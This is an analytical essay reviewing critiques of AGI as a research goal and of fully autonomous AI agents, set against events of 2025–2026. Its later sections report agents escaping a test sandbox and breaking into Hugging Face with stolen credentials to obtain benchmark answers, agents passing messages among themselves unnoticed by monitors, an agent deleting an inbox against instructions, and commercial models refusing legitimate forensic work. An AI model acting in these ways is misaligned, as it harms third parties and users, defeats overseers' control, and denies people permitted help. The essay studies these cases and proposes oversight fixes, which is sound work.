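The same assessment finds, however, that the definition doesn't settle whether a system qualifies if it does everything well when prompted. The definition also leaves out the ability to act autonomously. An AGI that fits it would therefore more easily meet the agents paper's condition, that any AGI should stop short of full autonomy, than one that fits the definition in OpenAI's charter.

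The scoring also depends on values. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on storing memories still gets nine points towards AGI for its speed. This raises the question of whether something that retains nothing new from one session to the next can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, the zero for memory would reduce GPT-5's total from 57 to zero, even though the model's abilities would be the same.

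A precise score can also be a poor guide for research. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, where the tests go up to calculus, so a laboratory trying to raise its score would have no reason to do further work on mathematics and a strong reason to work on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring human-level ability, not economic value, and that the score doesn't directly predict automation. It is a good measure of progress, as they intended. But a single percentage labeled "AGI" is also the sort of number that companies like to chase. Having people assess the tasks by hand, instead of running a fixed dataset, makes the score harder to game, but companies would be just as tempted to pursue it.

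### Replacing AGI with another single goal

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. The closest thing to a rival view is *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. It agrees that AGI is a bad goal for AI research. It argues that a goal for the field should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that every well-known definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests. It calls Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent, because that definition takes human ability as the model of generality and human ability isn't general.

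Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. They argue that people think Carlsen is good at chess only because other people are so bad at it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis and Musk are talking about what brains could do in principle and Goldfeder and colleagues about what they manage in a lifetime.

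The argument for specialization relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system that spreads its resources over everything will perform worse than one that concentrates on a few tasks. But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about have a lot in common, so practice on one can help with another, and general-purpose models performed well enough in 2026 to cast doubt on their prediction.

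Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to beat people at anything important that people do and can also take on useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. This is clearer than most definitions of AGI, but it leaves open who decides what is "important", a problem Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call Presuming Value-Neutrality. It is also still one goal for the whole field. Goldfeder and colleagues say it favours self-supervised learning and world models, which LeCun had promoted for years. These may well be the right approaches, but a pluralist would want others to get funding too.

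Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, raised a different doubt in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argued that no threshold of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because businesses need years to change how they work. If they are right, an announcement of AGI would give companies and governments very little guidance on what to do next, even if AGI were perfectly defined.

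### What AI researchers say they want

Salvaggio argues that most experts share the paper's priorities, citing a survey from a March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the report as saying that 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over "the direct pursuit of AGI", which 23% preferred.

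AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, so the companies trying to build AGI probably had little influence on the result. Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 77% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

The survey question's wording is a bigger problem. Hardly anyone would favor an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and a researcher could easily want to build AGI and want it to be safe enough to be worth having, so choosing safety first doesn't mean rejecting AGI as a goal. The survey does show that most respondents, when made to choose, would not pursue AGI regardless of the risks, but the paper claims much more than that.

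In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 4,260 AI researchers, though fewer than one in ten of those invited took part. They asked respondents for their biggest worry about AI. About 5% said hype, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat as a central danger, compared with 11% who said malicious use. Some of the others may also worry about hype, since they could give only one answer.

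## What the authors would build instead, and how it fits events since 2025

Both papers are mostly criticism and make their proposals near the end. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to adopt a shared set of autonomy levels, so that customers know how much freedom an agent has before they connect it to anything important. They want reliable ways for people to override an agent and clear boundaries on where it operates, backed by policy as well as software. They also want new ways to verify that an agent stays within its boundaries and cannot remove them.

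Levels and overrides both depend on verification. A developer can label a product "multi-step agent", but the label is wrong if the agent can find a way to run its own code, and an off-switch is useless if the agent can disable it. Verification would also determine which agents the ban covers, since the paper doesn't count an agent as fully autonomous if it provably can't leave its limits, however much code it writes. Without a way to prove this, nobody knows whether an agent can leave its limits until it does. The paper doesn't suggest a verification method or say how reliable one would have to be.

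The four researchers made their case to a wider audience in March 2025, in an *MIT Technology Review* article called *Why handing over total control to AI agents would be a huge mistake*. They gave more attention there to the benefits of agents. People with low vision or limited use of their hands could get things done online with simple commands, and agents could route traffic so that drivers escape a disaster faster. The researchers also expected people to soon blame their agents when something went wrong. As an alternative, they proposed open systems such as smolagents, because outsiders who can inspect how an agent works can check whether people control it.

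### Does smolagents fit?

The launch post for smolagents, quoted in *Agents, agents, better agents…*, introduced it as a toolkit for "simple agents that write actions in code". In many other toolkits, the model names one tool and its inputs at each step. With smolagents, the model normally writes a short Python program, which the toolkit runs before returning the result. To check ten possible meeting dates, the usual kind of agent makes ten separate requests, while a code-writing agent can write one loop that checks them all and keeps the free ones.

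Smolagents is fully autonomous by the table in the agents paper, because its model creates and executes new code. The scale in the smolagents launch post ended with multi-step agents and agents that start other agents, and the post treated code as a way of writing down actions rather than as a separate level of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues added the level for agents that create new code, then argued that nobody should build such agents. They can't have meant to condemn smolagents, because they were recommending it weeks later.

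Their definition fits the toolkit better. smolagents' built-in interpreter blocks code libraries that the developer hasn't approved and stops programs that run for too long. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that these restrictions don't provide complete protection, and developers can run the code in a sealed environment instead. If the code can't escape that environment, the agent isn't running code beyond its limits.

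But anyone can download smolagents, let the agent import any library, and run it on a laptop full of saved passwords, and Hugging Face can't stop them. Because the code is open, outsiders can check the safeguards, but users can also remove them. The launch post came closer to the authors' caution when it told developers to write an ordinary program instead of an agent wherever a fixed series of steps would do the job.

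### Specific goals, and more people choosing them

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make recommendations about research goals, not software. They want researchers to state goals in highly specific language, pursue many goals by many routes, and include more people in choosing those goals.

The researchers argue for specific language partly because vague goals give power to developers, who decide what a system does and can win support for one thing while building another. The paper calls this "conceptual arbitrage". Suppose a company tells a hospital that its software "understands patient records". The nurses may assume that it will notice a dangerous combination of drugs, when the company has only tested how well it writes summaries. If the company had said "summarizes records", the nurses would know to keep checking for dangerous combinations themselves.

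The people to include are users, experts in other fields, anyone the results affect, and the workers who label training data. The paper's example of what happens when they are left out is image recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, an error that was still occurring more than eight years after it became known.

The advice to "pursue many goals" leaves the hardest choice open, because a funder with one data center and forty worthwhile goals still has to decide which few to support. Wider inclusion is supposed to help, but the authors don't explain how a larger group would settle its disagreements. They also address their recommendations to "the AI community", while a few companies own most of the computing power. They recognize this and mention a US government program that gives researchers access to large computers, but they describe equal resources as an aspiration.

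### A specific goal doesn't require a specific system

Mitchell's early work on assistive technology shows what a specific goal looks like. The agents paper gives the example of a blind user on busy staircases, which a research team could turn into a goal such as "a blind traveler can get from the station entrance to the right platform without a fall or a wrong turn". This goal specifies the user, the task and what counts as failure, and the team can test it by asking blind travelers to make the trip.

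The team could meet the goal by building a cane with a sensor, or a phone app that runs on a general-purpose model, one trained for many tasks. If the app works better, nothing in the AGI paper's recommendations counts against using it. The closest objection in the paper is Generality Debt, the problem that testers can't check a system advertised for every environment. The team can address this by stating what the app is for and testing it in stations, without replacing the model.

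A scoped system has a stated purpose, which the AGI paper supports, and limits on what it can do, which the agents paper supports. Mitchell and colleagues come closest to supporting narrow systems when they discuss flexibility and warn that risk rises with an agent's ability to affect other systems and be affected by them. That is a good reason to connect the station app to the phone's camera but not to its owner's email. Still, an agent that handles someone's calendar, shopping and tax return could be semi-autonomous by their scale if people kept enough control. Neither paper shows that narrow models are safer or more effective than general ones.

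### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, where all four authors had worked when they wrote the agents paper. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The system reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. A later analysis counted more than 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

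Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly, OpenAI announced that the agents were running on its models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws. To measure the limits of their abilities, it had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters that block dangerous activity in its public products. The agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had intended to isolate, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

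The two companies' accounts leave some doubt about who noticed first. OpenAI wrote that its own security team discovered the activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was over. OpenAI's July statement gives no date for the discovery, so it doesn't rule out the sources' account. OpenAI also acknowledges there that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the companies were in contact.

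Many people saw the break-in as the event that critics of autonomous AI had been predicting. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers considered it the first real case of a loss of control over AI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research center on security and technology, titled her 2026 article *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. The break-in also closely matches a warning in the agents paper, where Mitchell and colleagues wrote that an agent able to create and run new code is "capable of creating breaches unforeseen by developers".

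Others blamed OpenAI. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, co-founder of a security start-up, said that the testing was normal but that OpenAI should probably have isolated its test environment from the rest of the world. Recorded Future made the same diagnosis in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) worried that talk of rogue AI would steer regulators towards the wrong fixes.

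*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) gives the best evidence for blaming the company. Weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's security staff found agents leaving messages for one another on a shared software service, and advised that the test could continue. When the agents' activity later disrupted that service, the staff who responded didn't know about the messages. They fixed the immediate fault and tightened access, and the test resumed. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning but wasn't running it. OpenAI's later tests indicated that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

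Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable override systems, but people at OpenAI were able to stop the test. They let it continue because nobody had put the warnings together. Singh proposes giving a safety team the findings from both research and security staff, along with the authority to refuse a restart. This is more useful than the agents paper's general call for human control because it specifies who needs which information and who can refuse.

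In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn the officials now investigating, including a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, that concentrating on how the models behaved may help OpenAI defend itself. Salvaggio, who co-wrote the AGI paper but not the agents paper, also objects to the word "rogue" in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) quotes Salvaggio's worry that the people who build and deploy these systems hide behind the results and blame "a system from nowhere".

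Higgins goes further and denies that the agents were "hacking" or "cheating", because either they had permission to reach Hugging Face or their restrictions were badly designed. The restrictions clearly failed, but by OpenAI's own account the models used stolen credentials to get the answers to a test, which is hacking and cheating even if the restrictions were weak. He has a stronger case that parts of the incident remain unexamined. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with OpenAI's cooperation, but its report didn't cover how well the safeguards worked.

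Blaming the company is compatible with the agents paper, which tells developers what not to build and so already treats them as responsible. The incident is more awkward for the ban itself, because OpenAI had set limits on its agents and the limits failed. It could have said in good faith that it was obeying a ban on agents that exceed their limits. Better containment and monitoring would have done more than the ban to prevent the break-in. A stricter ban on any agent that writes and runs its own code might have prevented the break-in, but it would also have ruled out the test, and OpenAI would know less about what its models can do.

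The break-in is a single case, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its public products have, so it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary coding agent escapes. But it does show that current models can get past real barriers, which the authors could only describe as a possibility in February 2025.

Hugging Face's response supports the case for agents that people direct. The company used analysis agents to go through the intruder's log, and they did in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. Hugging Face has a commercial reason to praise open models, but using one was a real advantage in this case.

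### How much autonomy people grant

AI companies want agents that can work for long periods without human intervention, as One Useful Thing, a newsletter about AI and work, observed after the break-in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that research has gone the same way partly because the usual benchmarks count only the tasks that an agent completes by itself, so an agent gets no credit for stopping to ask a sensible question.

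Users are granting more autonomy too. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The longest stretches of work without stopping nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

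So people seem to start by approving every action and later switch to watching and stepping in. This may be better oversight than it sounds, because approval easily becomes a reflex. However, people interrupt for many reasons, including a clumsy solution or a change of mind, so the higher interruption rate doesn't show that they catch dangerous actions. Experienced users also chose to keep using the product, and may have trusted it more from the start. And programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work, so stepping in late is fairly safe for them.

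Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that an AI agent deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to ask for confirmation first. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. She had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, and called the incident a "rookie mistake".

Her case supports the authors' requests for overrides and verification. An agent can fail to follow an instruction to ask first, so that instruction is not an override, and weeks of good behavior in a small test didn't predict what happened in the real inbox. But the case also makes the authors' dividing line, whether an agent can write code, look less important. A multi-step agent with a "delete" tool could have done the same damage without writing any code, and the agents paper would allow people to build one. Whether an agent can do something irreversible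 probably matters more to most users.

### A general-purpose model and a very specific goal

The mathematical results of late 2026 are a better test of the AGI paper. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model, according to *Understanding AI*'s *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),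 and outside computer checks also confirmed it, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This is about as specific as a research goal can be. Bernhard Riemann had stated it 167 years earlier. The AGI paper says researchers can pass off partial results as success when a goal is vague, but nobody could do that here. The result also shows that a specific goal doesn't require a narrow system, because the tool was a model that people also use to write emails. That counts against the paper's argument if it is read as a case for narrow systems.

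Supporters of AGI can instead argue that companies built these models because they were aiming for something very general, and that this led to a famous proof. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that the same money and computing power might have produced more if spread over many specific goals. Nobody can test that, but the critics have a harder case to make than they did in February 2025, when they could point to the hype around AGI and had fewer results of this size to explain.

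The amount of human guidance also varied. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician, guided a team of Google DeepMind's agents to a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, another problem in number theory, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size.

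Working without human input is less worrying in mathematics because people can check the answer without following the work. No one could read 17 million lines, but the Lean checker can verify them, and it is a small program that people understand and whose result the model can't change by arguing. It provides the kind of verification that Mitchell and colleagues want, although it checks only the proof, not how the agent behaved while looking for it. The models in ExploitGym also had a specific goal, and they went after the answers on another company's servers. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on reaching the goal.
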